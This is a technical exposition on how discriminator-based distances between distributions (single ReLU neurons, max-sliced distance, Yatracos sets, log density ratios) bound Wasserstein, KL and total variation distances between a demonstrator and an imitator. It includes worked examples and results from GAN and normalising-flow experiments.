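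The unit ball can hold only a limited number of pancakes, which limits r. At the largest r that fits, W1 is about ρ and the max-sliced distance is about ρ^(1+d/2), which matches Bobkov and Götze's bound. For d = 10 and ρ = 0.01, with constants set to 1, the max-sliced distance is 10⁻¹². The rigorous proof replaces the Gaussians with bounded discs and places them at random to keep them apart.

The pancake construction shows that the max-sliced distance and W1 are not equal up to constant factors in two or more dimensions. *Stability of the k-Plane Transform on Measures* (Terzioglu and Murray, 2026) repeats an earlier claim that they are.

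### The exact exponent for one neuron

Niles-Weed and Shkrob state their theorem for projections, but it also implies a limit for neurons. A ReLU neuron with weights of length 1 is a 1-Lipschitz function of one projection, so the one-neuron distance d_F is at most the max-sliced distance. If W1 ≤ C·d_F^β held for all pairs of distributions on the unit ball, the same bound would hold with the max-sliced distance in place of d_F. Their theorem rules this out for β > 2/(d+2).

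One can also infer that 2/(d+3) is the true exponent for one neuron, up to logarithms. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, the approximation error ε(r) for a function g equals half the largest value of |E_p[g] − E_q[g]| − r·d_F(p, q) over all pairs of distributions. (The bound |E_p[g] − E_q[g]| ≤ 2ε(r) + r·d_F(p, q) is therefore tight for each fixed r.) If W1 ≤ C·d_F^β held with β above 2/(d+3), ε(r) would have to fall faster than r^(−2/(d+1)) for every 1-Lipschitz function. Yang and Zhou showed this is impossible, apart from logarithmic factors.

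A one-dimensional example shows why a neuron is weaker than a projection. Consider 200 positions on a line, spaced 0.005 apart. Let p be uniform on positions 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and so on, and let q be uniform on positions 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on. Each point of p has a partner in q one step away, so W1 = 0.005. The max-sliced distance is also 0.005, because the only projection is the line itself. A neuron's gap is the difference between its averages under p and q. Since p lies to the left of q in one pair and to the right in the next, and a neuron has only one kink, the pairs' contributions to this gap mostly cancel. No ReLU neuron of slope 1 has a gap above 0.00005, a hundredth of W1. Halving the spacing on the same interval halves W1 but divides the neuron's gap by four, so W1 scales as the square root of the gap. This matches the exponent 2/(d+3), which is ½ at d = 1.

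### What a distance of 10⁻⁶ guarantees

The table shows the largest W1 on the unit ball that remains possible when the measured distance is 10⁻⁶, with constants set to 1.

| Measured distance | Exponent | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron | 2/(d+3) | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Max-sliced distance | 2/(d+2) | 0.10 | 0.76 |

An imitator that always outputs the centre of the unit ball is within W1 distance 1 of every distribution on the ball, so a guarantee of 0.76 is weak. Even the figures for d = 10 are optimistic, because Bobkov and Götze's constant of 18 raises the bound from 0.10 to 1.8, and W1 on the unit ball never exceeds 2. Guaranteeing a W1 distance of at most 0.1 in 100 dimensions would require a one-neuron distance of about 10⁻⁵¹.

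These are worst-case figures. Two distributions with a one-neuron distance of 10⁻⁶ may well be much closer in W1 than 0.76, but we cannot conclude this from the one-neuron distance alone.

A stronger discriminator would not help much, because W1 is hard to learn from samples. Estimating a gap of 10⁻⁶ takes about 10¹² samples. Zhang and colleagues compared an imitator that minimises the one-neuron distance on m samples with one that minimises the bounded-Lipschitz distance directly. If the imitator can match the demonstrator exactly and the search is perfect, the one-neuron method approaches the demonstrator at a rate of about m^(−1/(d+3)), and the direct method at about m^(−1/d). For m = 10¹² and d = 100, both come to 0.76. In 10 dimensions the direct method is better, at 0.06 against 0.12. Doing much better in high dimensions requires assumptions about the distributions.

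### Gaussian distributions

The one-neuron bound becomes linear when p and q are both Gaussian. Bai and colleagues consider Gaussians whose mean has length at most D and whose standard deviation in every direction lies between σ_min and σ_max. Their discriminators are single ReLU neurons with |v| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ D. For any two such Gaussians,

c × σ_min/(σ_max·√d) × W1(p, q) ≤ d_F(p, q) ≤ W1(p, q),

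and their proof gives c = 1/(2√(2π)), about 0.2. For equal σ_min and σ_max, d = 100 and d_F = 10⁻⁶, W1 is at most about 0.00005, compared with 0.76 for arbitrary distributions on the unit ball. If the largest standard deviation is 1,000 times the smallest, the bound rises to 0.05.

The factor √d does not come from differences in the mean. Suppose q is p shifted by a vector of length s, so the two have the same covariance. Then W1 = s, and the mean of the projection t onto the shift direction also differs by s between p and q. Since t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0), the mean of at least one of these two neurons differs by s/2 or more. So W1 ≤ 2·d_F in any dimension.

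A change of scale is harder for one neuron to detect. Let p be the standard Gaussian in d dimensions and let q be the same distribution stretched by a factor 1 + δ. Stretching moves each point x by δ|x|, and a typical |x| is close to √d, so W1 is about δ√d. But the standard deviation of every one-dimensional projection only changes from 1 to 1 + δ. The best neuron has its kink at the mean and a gap of δ/√(2π), about 0.4δ, for every d. For d = 100 and δ = 0.1, W1 is about 1 and the one-neuron distance is 0.04.

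Each of the d coordinates contributes a little to the change in length, and a single neuron depends on only one direction, while the function |x| combines all the contributions. This function is proportional to the average of |θ·x| over all directions θ, and its variation norm is about 2.5√d. Multiplying this norm by the gap 0.4δ gives δ√d, which is W1. Bai and colleagues note that removing the factor √d requires going beyond Lipschitz functions of one-dimensional projections, since the max-sliced distance between two spherical Gaussians that differ in scale is about W1/√d.

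The sampling gap is also small for this class. Bai and colleagues bound its Rademacher complexity on n samples by a constant times (D + σ_max·√d)/√n. If D, σ_min, σ_max and all constants equal 1, about 1.2 million samples are enough for a W1 error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

The memorising imitator is not Gaussian, so it does not contradict the theorem, which requires both distributions to be Gaussian. A user of the bound has to know from another source that this requirement is met, because a small one-neuron distance does not show that either distribution is Gaussian.

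Bai and colleagues also treat mixtures of k Gaussians with identity covariance and means of length at most D. They use a different discriminator, the difference of two small networks that can each compute the log density of a mixture. The bound becomes W1 ≤ √((D² + 1)·d_F), which contains neither the dimension d nor k. For D = 3 and d_F = 10⁻⁶, it is about 0.003. The number of samples needed still grows roughly in proportion to k·d.

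### Distributions with few possible outputs

The bound also becomes linear if p and q each put all their probability on at most N points, or atoms. Doss, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal estimation of high-dimensional location Gaussian mixtures*, proved that in this case

W1(p, q) ≤ √d × N² × (max-sliced distance).

The argument relies on a direction along which projection doesn't shorten any vector from an atom of p to an atom of q too much. A random projection typically shortens a vector by a factor of about √d, and shortens it by a further factor of N² or more with probability only about 1/N². Since there are at most N² such vectors, some direction shortens none of them by more than a factor of about √d·N². The optimal way to move the projected mass along that direction also gives a way to move the original mass, with an average distance at most about √d·N² times as large.

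For N = 10, d = 100 and a max-sliced distance of 10⁻⁶, W1 is at most 0.001. For N = 1,000, with the same d and max-sliced distance, the bound is 10, which is uninformative on the unit ball because W1 there is never more than 2.

The bound weakens further when the discriminator is a single ReLU neuron, as we can infer from the variation norm. On a line, the 1-Lipschitz function that attains W1 between two N-atom distributions is a zigzag with fewer than 2N kinks, so its variation norm is at most about 6N on the unit ball. Combining this with the bound of Doss and colleagues gives W1 ≤ 6√d·N³·d_F. With d_F = 10⁻⁶ and d = 100, the bound is 0.06 for N = 10 but vacuous for N = 100. At the same d_F, it is also vacuous for the memorising imitator of the previous section, which had N = 1.6 billion.

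Niles-Weed and Shkrob need only one of the two distributions, q, to be discrete. They assume that moving every point of p to its nearest atom of q turns p into q. Then W1 is at most a universal constant times √d·K times the max-sliced distance, where K measures how crowded the atoms are. For each point x of p, we divide the distance to its nearest atom by the distance to each atom and add up these ratios. K is the largest total over all x, and it always lies between 1 and the number of atoms N. If the nearest atom is 0.1 away and 99 others are at distance 1, the total is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, far below N = 100.

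The same bound holds for the sliced distance, which averages W1 over the projections onto all directions and so never exceeds the max-sliced distance. Niles-Weed and Shkrob also constructed examples in which the factor K is necessary for the sliced distance, up to powers of log K. The condition on nearest atoms is strong. Under it, q must give each atom exactly the probability that p gives to the region closest to that atom, so an imitator that produces the right outputs with the wrong frequencies fails the condition.

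### What width and depth add

Practical discriminators have many neurons in many layers, but adding neurons to a single hidden layer does not change the distance if the total weight stays fixed. *Depth and Feature Learning are Provably Beneficial for Neural Network Discriminators* (Domingo-Enrich, 2021) considers networks with one hidden layer and limits the sum, over neurons, of the absolute output weight times the length of the inner weights. The gap between the network's average outputs on the two distributions is linear in the output weights, so a single neuron that uses the whole limit achieves the largest gap. If the limit increases with each added neuron, the distance grows only as much as it would if we scaled up one neuron's output.

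A brute-force alternative is a network large enough to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function to within ε. The total weight no longer matters, and W1 ≤ d_F + 2ε. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) gives an explicit error for networks with width proportional to N and depth proportional to L. For 1-Lipschitz functions on the unit cube it is at most

131 × √d × (N²·L²·log₃(N + 2))^(−1/d).

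To bring this down to 0.1 in 10 dimensions, N·L has to exceed 10¹⁷. Even if we replace the factor 131√d with 1 and ignore the logarithm, N·L has to be 10⁵ in 10 dimensions and 10⁵⁰ in 100. The rate is optimal. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) reaches it for functions of any smoothness with weights of bounded size, but for Lipschitz functions the exponent is still 1/d. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (2022) studies network classes controlled by a limit on the weights instead of the number of parameters. It proves that GANs with suitably chosen discriminators of this kind learn at the optimal rate, which is slow in high dimensions unless the distributions have more structure.

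Depth does help with particular pairs of distributions. Domingo-Enrich starts from a grid of points in d dimensions whose coordinates are each −3/2, −1/2, 1/2 or 3/2. One distribution uses the points whose coordinates have a positive product, the other uses the points with a negative product, and both have a little Gaussian noise added. A network with two hidden layers, of width proportional to d and with bounded weights, separates the two distributions by a gap of order 1/d². For any network with one hidden layer and similarly bounded weights, whatever its width, the gap is at most of order d² × 0.77^d. At d = 200, with constants set to 1, the gap for two hidden layers is 0.000025 and the upper bound for one is about 10⁻¹⁸.

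The sign of the product of the coordinates depends on whether an odd or even number of them are negative, and any single projection gives little information about this. A network with two hidden layers can process each coordinate separately in the first layer and then act on the sum of the results in the second.

A deeper discriminator detects some differences that a shallow one misses, but deep networks, like shallow ones, can fail to distinguish a distribution from one that memorises samples from it. For arbitrary pairs of distributions in high dimensions, a small neural-network distance therefore still leaves W1 almost unconstrained.

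Training the inner weights also matters. Domingo-Enrich compared networks with one hidden layer to a fixed-kernel discriminator, which amounts to an infinitely wide layer with random inner weights and trained output weights. The two distributions differ by a high-frequency ripple along one direction. A trained neuron can align with that direction, giving a gap of order 1/(d·log d), while the fixed-kernel gap is at most of order d × exp(−(√d − 1)²/16). At d = 1,000, again with constants set to 1, the gaps are about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻²³. Choosing the direction also helps with projections. Carlier, Figalli and colleagues proved that averaging W1 over all directions, instead of taking the largest value, lowers the best possible exponent from 2/(d+2) to 1/d in three or more dimensions.

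## Bounding KL divergence and total variation with the right test functions

Bounding W1 for all distributions requires a discriminator class F that approximates every 1-Lipschitz function, which is why the bounds are so weak in high dimensions. For a restricted generator class G, F only has to contain or approximate one function for each pair p and q in G, because the gap of that function is enough to bound a strong distance between p and q. The table lists these functions and the bound that holds on G when F contains them.

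| Distance | Test function for p and q | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest gap | W1 ≤ d_F |
| KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) | log p(x) − log q(x) | KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ≤ d_F |
| TV | 1 where p(x) > q(x), 0 elsewhere | TV ≤ d_F |
| TV | p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) | TV ≤ √d_F |

### The log density ratio

Write r(x) = log p(x) − log q(x). KL(p‖q) is the average of r under p, and KL(q‖p) is the average of −r under q. Adding them gives the symmetrised KL, which we call S:

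S(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = E_p[r] − E_q[r].

The right-hand side is a gap between two averages, like the gaps in an IPM, except that r changes with the pair. If r is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions in F, the variation-norm inequality applies to it, and Zhang and colleagues obtain

S(p, q) ≤ (variation norm of r) × d_F(p, q).

Both KL divergences are nonnegative, so each is at most S. Adding a constant to a function doesn't change its variation norm, so F doesn't have to represent the normalising constants of p and q, which are often the hardest part of a density to compute.

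The same bound covers TV. Pinsker's inequality gives 2·TV² ≤ KL in each order, and adding the two gives 4·TV² ≤ S, or

TV ≤ ½√S.

The KL bound is exact for a shifted Gaussian. Let p be a normal distribution with identity covariance and let q be p shifted by a vector of length δ. The quadratic terms in the two log densities cancel, so r is a linear function with slope δ. Take F to be the linear functions v·x with |v| ≤ 1. Then d_F and the variation norm of r both equal δ, so the bound is δ². KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are each δ²/2, so their sum S is also δ², in any dimension. For δ = 0.1, S is 0.01 and the bound on TV is 0.05, while the true TV is 0.04. Replacing the linear functions with single ReLU neurons at most doubles the KL bound, since a linear function is the difference of two neurons.

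Two Gaussians with different covariances have a quadratic r, which no finite sum of ReLU neurons can represent. Bai and colleagues nevertheless bound KL by the one-neuron distance for their class of Gaussians. The slope of a Gaussian log density grows only linearly with |x|, so its gap is at most a constant times W2, and their proof already bounds W2 by the one-neuron distance. Up to a universal constant, the result is

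S ≤ √d · σ_max · (√d · σ_max + D) / σ_min³ × d_F.

When d = 100 and D, σ_min and σ_max all equal 1, the factor is 110. Lowering σ_min to 0.1 multiplies the factor by 1,000.

### When F only approximates the ratio

Suppose F contains a function f that stays within ε of r everywhere. Replacing r by f changes the average under p by at most ε and the average under q by at most ε, so

S ≤ d_F + 2ε.

Bai and colleagues state this bound as a lemma with ε in place of 2ε, but that version can fail. Consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 under p and 0.1 under q. Then r is log 9 ≈ 2.20 on heads and −2.20 on tails, and S is 3.52. Let F contain only the function that is 1.20 on heads and −1.20 on tails, so that ε = 1. Its gap is 1.92, which is 1.6 below S and so falls short by more than ε.

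If a function takes values between −ε and ε, its expectations under the two distributions differ by at most 2ε·TV, so S ≤ d_F + 2ε·TV. The bound S ≤ d_F + ε therefore holds whenever TV is at most ½, but the coins have a TV of 0.8.

We can take this further by substituting TV ≤ ½√S, which gives S ≤ d_F + ε√S. Since ε√S is at most ½S + ½ε²,

S ≤ 2·d_F + ε².

For ε = 0.1 and d_F = 0.01, the simple bound is 0.21 and this bound is 0.03. This bound depends on the square of the approximation error, so a moderately good approximation of the log density ratio is enough.

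The improvement also holds for ratios that F can approximate more closely only by using more total weight. Suppose a total weight R leaves an error of R^(−κ). Zhang and colleagues then bound S by a constant times d_F^(κ/(κ+1)), and using the squared error raises the exponent to 2κ/(2κ+1). With κ = 1, d_F = 10⁻⁶ and constants set to 1, the bound on S falls from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁴.

### The compatibility coefficient

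A learner has only samples from p and may pick any member of G. Zhang and colleagues handle this with the *compatibility coefficient* Λ, the largest variation norm of log g − log p over all g in G. Suppose that every function in F takes values between −Δ and Δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an imitator q trained on m samples satisfies

KL(p‖q) ≤ Λ × ( 4·R_m(F, p) + 2Δ√(2·log(1/δ)/m) + Δ√(2·K) + search error ),

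where K is the smallest KL(p‖g) over g in G. (Their statement of the theorem omits the 2 in front of K, but their proof includes it.) The R_m term and the term after it come from sampling, and the K term measures how well G can fit the demonstrator at all.

Enlarging F lowers Λ but raises R_m. Enlarging G lowers K but can raise Λ. *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (2018) describes a similar trade-off for TV. With F fixed, a richer G contains distributions closer to the demonstrator, but it may also contain distributions that are far from the demonstrator in TV and that F cannot distinguish from it.

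The bound can be loose even when Λ is finite. With Λ = 100, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees a KL below 0.1 only if the sum in brackets is below 0.001. Getting the second term alone below that takes about 24 million samples. If the best member of G has a KL of 0.005 from the demonstrator, the third term adds 10 to the bound. Λ also depends on the demonstrator's density, so nobody can compute it from samples without further assumptions.

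### Exponential families

The log density ratio is especially simple in an *exponential family*, a set of distributions with densities

p_θ(x) = exp(θ·T(x)) / Z(θ).

Here T is a fixed function that describes x with k numbers, the *sufficient statistics*, and θ is a vector of k parameters. Coin flips belong to this kind of family, with T(x) = 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Gaussians with identity covariance also do, with T(x) = x, if we allow the density an extra factor that doesn't depend on θ.

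For two members with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, r is (θ₁ − θ₂)·T(x) plus a constant, which is linear in the statistics. Bai and colleagues therefore use the discriminators v·T(x) with |v| ≤ 1. The largest gap is the length of the difference between the two average statistics:

d_F(p, q) = | E_p[T] − E_q[T] |.

The variation norm of r is at most |θ₁ − θ₂|, so S ≤ |θ₁ − θ₂| × d_F. To get a bound in terms of d_F alone, we have to know that distributions with similar average statistics have similar parameters. The curvature of log Z determines this. Its gradient at θ is the average of T under p_θ, and its second derivative is the covariance matrix of T. Bai and colleagues assume that the curvature lies between γ and β in every direction. Moving θ by a distance t then moves the average statistics by at least γt and at most βt. It follows that |θ₁ − θ₂| ≤ d_F/γ, and hence

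S ≤ d_F² / γ.

This uses only the lower curvature bound γ. The upper bound β matters in the other direction, where it limits how large d_F can be when KL is small. The theorem of Bai and colleagues combines the two directions:

(γ/√β) × √KL(p‖q) ≤ d_F ≤ (β/√γ) × √KL(p‖q).

Their proof gives an extra factor of √2 on the right, and the shifted Gaussian shows that this factor is needed. In that example, γ = β = 1, d_F = δ and √KL = δ/√2, so without the factor the inequality would require δ ≤ δ/√2, which is false for δ > 0.

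The constant γ is small when some combination of the statistics hardly varies. Suppose a demonstrator leaks a password in one conversation in a thousand and the imitator in one in a million, and let T be 1 if a conversation leaks it and 0 otherwise. Then d_F is 0.001 and the parameters differ by 6.9, so S is 0.0069. But the variance of T under the imitator is only 10⁻⁶, so the bound d_F²/γ is about 1. As the imitator's leak rate goes to zero, so does γ, and the bound becomes useless.

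In exponential families, adversarial training and likelihood training can have the same solution. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the average of the sufficient statistic T over the samples minus its average under the model p_θ. Likelihood training stops where these averages are equal, which is also where the discriminator's gap on the samples is zero.

If the sample space has a finite diameter D, Pinsker's inequality extends the bound to W1:

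W1 ≤ D × TV ≤ (D/2) × √S ≤ D/(2√γ) × d_F.

This gives the lower bound d_F ≥ (2√γ/D) × W1. The theorem of Bai and colleagues instead prints the lower bound as (Dγ/√β) × W1, up to a universal constant, with the diameter D in the numerator. That cannot be right. Suppose two coins have outcomes at positions 0 and 100 and heads probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, and T equals 1 for heads. Then d_F = 0.01 and W1 = 1, but the printed lower bound on d_F is about 50. The corrected bound gives W1 ≤ 1, which is nearly exact.

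On unbounded spaces D is infinite, so the Bobkov–Götze inequality replaces Pinsker's. If every 1-Lipschitz function of a draw from p has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then W1² ≤ 2σ²·KL(q‖p) for every q. When p and q both meet this condition, adding the inequalities for the two orders gives W1² ≤ σ²·S. Bai and colleagues derived the previous section's bound for Gaussian mixtures this way. Their discriminators compute r exactly, so S ≤ d_F, and the mixtures meet the condition with σ² = D² + 1, where D now denotes an upper bound on the length of the component means.

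### Yatracos sets for total variation

The set where p(x) > q(x) is the event whose probability differs most between p and q, and the difference is exactly TV. The collection of these sets for all pairs in G is the *Yatracos class* of G, named after Yannis Yatracos, who introduced the idea in 1985. If F consists of the indicator functions of these sets, then d_F equals TV for every pair in G. For Gaussians with identity covariance, each set is a half-space whose boundary runs midway between the two means.

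We can't reliably estimate d_F from samples when F contains all events, as the first section showed, but we can when F contains only the Yatracos sets. There is one such set for each pair of candidate distributions, so a million candidates give about 5 × 10¹¹ sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 161,000 samples are enough to estimate the probabilities of all these sets to within 0.01, with 99% confidence.

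An infinite G has infinitely many Yatracos sets. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes the standard remedy. Choose a finite list of distributions such that every member of G lies within η of one of them in TV, and use only the sets from the list. For any p and q in G,

d_F ≤ TV ≤ d_F + 4η.

Replacing p and q with their nearest neighbours on the list changes TV and d_F by at most 2η each, and TV equals d_F for any two members of the list.

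Another approach measures the size of the whole class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its sets can split in every possible way. *Some techniques in density estimation* (2018) uses the VC dimension to bound the number of samples needed. Learning is sometimes possible even when the VC dimension is infinite. For example, the Yatracos class of the log-concave densities (those whose logarithm is a concave function) has infinite VC dimension, but piecewise linear densities approximate log-concave densities well. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) restates the near-optimal learning guarantee in TV that follows from this approximation.

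A neural network with a bounded Lipschitz constant cannot compute an indicator function, which jumps from 0 to 1. A sigmoid, the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), can approximate the jump if its slope is large enough. *Robust Estimation for Kernel Exponential Families with Smoothed Total Variation Distances* (2024) uses this approximation for exponential families, where the Yatracos sets are half-spaces in the statistics. When a fraction ε of the samples are contaminated, the TV error is of order ε + √(k/n) for k statistics and n samples. According to the analysis, the limit on the discriminator's weights should be looser than the limit on the generator's, so that the sigmoid can be steep.

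We can also apply the sigmoid to the log density ratio itself. The result is p/(p + q), which is the best possible discriminator for the original GAN. Its gap works out to

½ × ∫ (p − q)² / (p + q),

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at least TV². So if F contains p/(p + q) for every pair in G, then TV ≤ √d_F. Unlike r, this function never leaves the range from 0 to 1. When p and q have no outcome in common, it equals 1 on everything p produces and 0 on everything q produces, and the bound correctly allows a TV of 1.

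### When the demonstrator is outside the generator class

So far p and q have both belonged to G, apart from the compatibility bound. For TV we can drop this assumption for the demonstrator at a known price. Let F contain the indicators of the Yatracos sets of G, let q be the imitator, and let g be any other member of G. Then

TV(p, q) ≤ TV(p, g) + TV(g, q)
= TV(p, g) + d_F(g, q)
≤ TV(p, g) + d_F(g, p) + d_F(p, q)
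≤ 2·TV(p, g) + d_F(p, q).

The equality holds because g and q are both in G. The other steps use the triangle inequality and the fact that d_F never exceeds TV. Since g was arbitrary,

TV(p, q) ≤ 2 × (smallest TV(p, g) over g in G) + d_F(p, q).

The factor 2 cannot be improved. Let G contain two distributions on four outcomes, g = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and q = (0.24, 0.01, 0.26, 0.49), and let the demonstrator be p = (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The Yatracos set consists of the first two outcomes, whose total probability is 0.25 under both p and q, so d_F(p, q) = 0. But TV(p, q) is 0.48, nearly twice the TV of 0.25 between p and g.

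Minimum-distance estimation turns this into a learning method: pick the member of G whose probabilities for the Yatracos sets are closest to the observed frequencies. Adversarial training does the same thing with neural networks in place of the sets. Because the learner minimises the distance to the sample p̂ instead of to p, the bound becomes

TV(p, q) ≤ 3 × (smallest TV(p, g) over g in G) + 2·d_F(p, p̂).

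Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi developed the method in their 2001 book on density estimation. *Lower bounds and aggregation in density estimation* quotes their result for M candidates and n samples, which is that the expected L1 error is at most three times the L1 error of the best candidate plus √(log M / n). L1 distance is twice TV. Yatracos had already obtained the factor 3. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) notes that no method can have a factor below 2 in general, even if it may output distributions outside G.

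The method selects a good candidate without measuring its error. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness* (2021) stresses that accurately estimating the error of even one candidate would take many more samples than choosing among all of them. The observable d_F(p, q) can be near zero while the distance from p to G, which the bound multiplies by 2, stays unknown. Someone who reports a small d_F therefore has to justify separately that the demonstrator is close to G.

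KL has no comparable guarantee, because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality and a rare outcome can dominate it. Let G be the one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1, and let the demonstrator draw from N(0, 1) with probability 0.999 and from N(100, 1) with probability 0.001. The demonstrator's TV to N(0, 1) is at most 0.001, so the TV bound is 0.002 + d_F. But KL(p‖g) is about 5 for the best g in G. If the demonstrator sometimes produces an output that no member of G can produce, KL(p‖g) is infinite for every g, however rare the output. Bai and colleagues point out that their lemma still applies if F approximates log p − log q for the real demonstrator p. But then the designer of F needs to know the form of p, not just G.

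### Where the KL bound fails

If p and q have no outcome in common, KL is infinite in both directions, but a function with values between −Δ and Δ has a gap of at most 2Δ, so no multiple of d_F can bound KL. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound is also vacuous if one distribution is an empirical measure and the other has a density, as with the memorising imitator from the second section.

Densities with narrow peaks cause the same problem more gradually. For Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means s apart, r has slope s/σ² and S is s²/σ². When σ = 0.01, means only 0.1 apart give S = 100. The bound is still exact for linear discriminators, but the variation norm of r is 1,000.

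An imitator that is too narrow does even worse. If the demonstrator p is N(0, 0.01²) and the imitator q is N(0, 0.0001²), W1 is only 0.008, so a discriminator with a modest Lipschitz constant has nearly the same average output on both. KL(q‖p) is 4.1, since q's outputs are all plausible under p, but KL(p‖q) is about 4,995, because q gives extremely low density to most of what p produces. In long text, the log density ratio can grow even without narrow peaks, since it adds up over the tokens.

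### Likelihood and adversarial training in practice

In 2017 two groups trained image generators adversarially and tracked their exact likelihoods. Most GANs have no computable density, so both groups used normalising flows, which are invertible networks. We find the density of an image by running the network backwards to recover the noise and correcting for how much the network stretches volume.

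In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained the same flow by maximum likelihood, as a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), and with a sum of the two objectives. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Negative log-likelihood is in bits per dimension (per colour value), and lower is better. The Inception score rates samples with a pretrained classifier, and higher is better.

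| Training | Negative log-likelihood | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| WGAN | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

A model that assigns equal probability to all images scores 8 bits per dimension, so the WGAN did worse than a uniform model. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, and the difference between two models' average negative log-likelihoods equals their difference in KL(p‖q). KL(p‖q) was therefore about 15,300 bits higher for the WGAN than for the maximum-likelihood model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap was 1,730 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

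The likelihood got steadily worse during training while the WGAN loss fell and the samples improved. Likelihoods on training and held-out images were nearly identical, so memorisation was not the cause. Grover and colleagues also tested a baseline that places a Gaussian of fixed width around every training image. For suitable widths it beat the WGAN on both likelihood and sample quality, so a good Inception score does not show that a generator has learned much beyond its training set.

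Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, found the same effect on small CelebA faces. Maximum likelihood gave 4.27 bits per dimension on held-out faces and 4.35 on the model's own samples. With WGAN training, the held-out score became worse than a uniform distribution's, while the model's own samples scored −1.12. (A density can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm negative.) All 19,867 held-out faces had low likelihood, so a few outliers cannot explain the result. The generator had put its probability into a region with almost no volume, like the narrow Gaussian above but in thousands of dimensions.

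Danihelka and colleagues also ran the flow backwards on real faces. If the generator matched the data, the recovered noise would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second noise variable instead had mean 1.62 and standard deviation 8.96, so its square averages about 83 on real faces and 1 on generated ones. This square is a term in log q, and hence in the log density ratio. A function that separates the two distributions very well therefore existed, but either training had not found it or the critic could not express it with weights clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01.

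Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to log density ratios that are too steep for the discriminator class, and they tested this on small examples. When the data came from a two-dimensional Gaussian, likelihood rose whether the discriminator class was a network with 500 neurons or a set of quadratic functions. Final likelihood was higher with the quadratic class, which contains the log density ratios up to scale. They then used a mixture of eight Gaussians with standard deviation 0.014 and a generator class that contained it. The WGAN samples became nearly indistinguishable from the data, but the log-likelihood was minus infinity more than half the time. When finite, it was about 2.0, compared with 2.7 for maximum likelihood and about 3.6 for the true distribution. Maximum likelihood training got stuck and failed to recover all eight components.

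Bai and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the *Flow-GAN* results. Their theory guarantees that successful adversarial training bounds KL if an invertible network can generate the data and F contains the log density ratios, which a slightly deeper network can compute. They infer that no invertible network can generate real images. This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it, because the critics were ordinary convolutional networks, which lack this guarantee. The eight-Gaussian example also shows that likelihood can collapse even when the generator class contains the true distribution.

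Bai and colleagues ran experiments on data from a random invertible network in 10 dimensions, using discriminators designed to contain the log density ratios. KL started between 10 and 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. Across pairs of slightly different generators, the logarithms of S and of the neural-net distance had a correlation of 0.73. Ordinary fully connected discriminators gave a similar correlation, 0.75, but ranked separate training runs less reliably. So the theory holds on small problems that meet its conditions, and ordinary discriminators may be good enough there.

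More recent work changes the objective. Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study a version of KL that allows only L-Lipschitz test functions:

max over L-Lipschitz f of ( E_p[f] − E_q[e^(f−1)] ).

This quantity is at most KL(p‖q) and at most L × W1, so it stays finite when KL is infinite. For two point masses at distance ε, it equals Lε. As L grows, it tends to KL, and Pinto and Birmpa prove that, under suitable conditions, the best discriminators converge too. They suggest starting training with a small L and raising it as the imitator approaches the demonstrator, but leave open whether this is efficient. For the narrow Gaussian, where W1 = 0.008 and KL(p‖q) = 4,995, L must exceed about 600,000 before the quantity can come close to KL.

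## Generators that are invertible or injective networks

For Gaussians and exponential families, we can write down the log density ratio and choose F to contain it. This is harder for neural-network generators, because computing the density at an output x requires finding every noise input that maps to x and how much the network stretches space around each one. Bai and colleagues showed that this becomes manageable when the network is invertible, because only one input then maps to each output. A discriminator one layer deeper than the generator can compute the log density, and a small neural-net distance then bounds KL, TV and W1.

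### Restricted approximability

A discriminator class F has *restricted approximability* with respect to a generator class G and a demonstrator p if, for every q in G,

a(W1(p, q)) ≲ d_F(p, q) ≲ b(W1(p, q)).

Here a and b are increasing functions that equal 0 at 0, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". In most of Bai and colleagues' results, b(t) = t and a(t) = t^α with α between 1 and 2. The one-neuron bound for Gaussians has α = 1, and the bound for Gaussian mixtures has α = 2.

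The lower function a limits how much of the demonstrator's behaviour an imitator can omit. Suppose a small d_F guarantees that W1 is at most 0.01, and the imitator produces nothing within distance 1 of some of the demonstrator's modes. Any transport must move the probability in those modes a distance of at least 1, so those modes together hold at most 1% of the demonstrator's probability.

If training ends with a large d_F, the upper function b guarantees that the imitator is far from the demonstrator in W1, so the large value is not just the result of an oversensitive discriminator. If every function in F is K-Lipschitz, this upper bound holds for all distributions with b(t) = Kt.

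Bai and colleagues assume the *realizable* case, where the demonstrator belongs to G, so the two bounds need to hold only for pairs in G.

### Conditions on the generator

The generator draws a vector z of d independent normal variables with mean 0 and passes it through ℓ layers:

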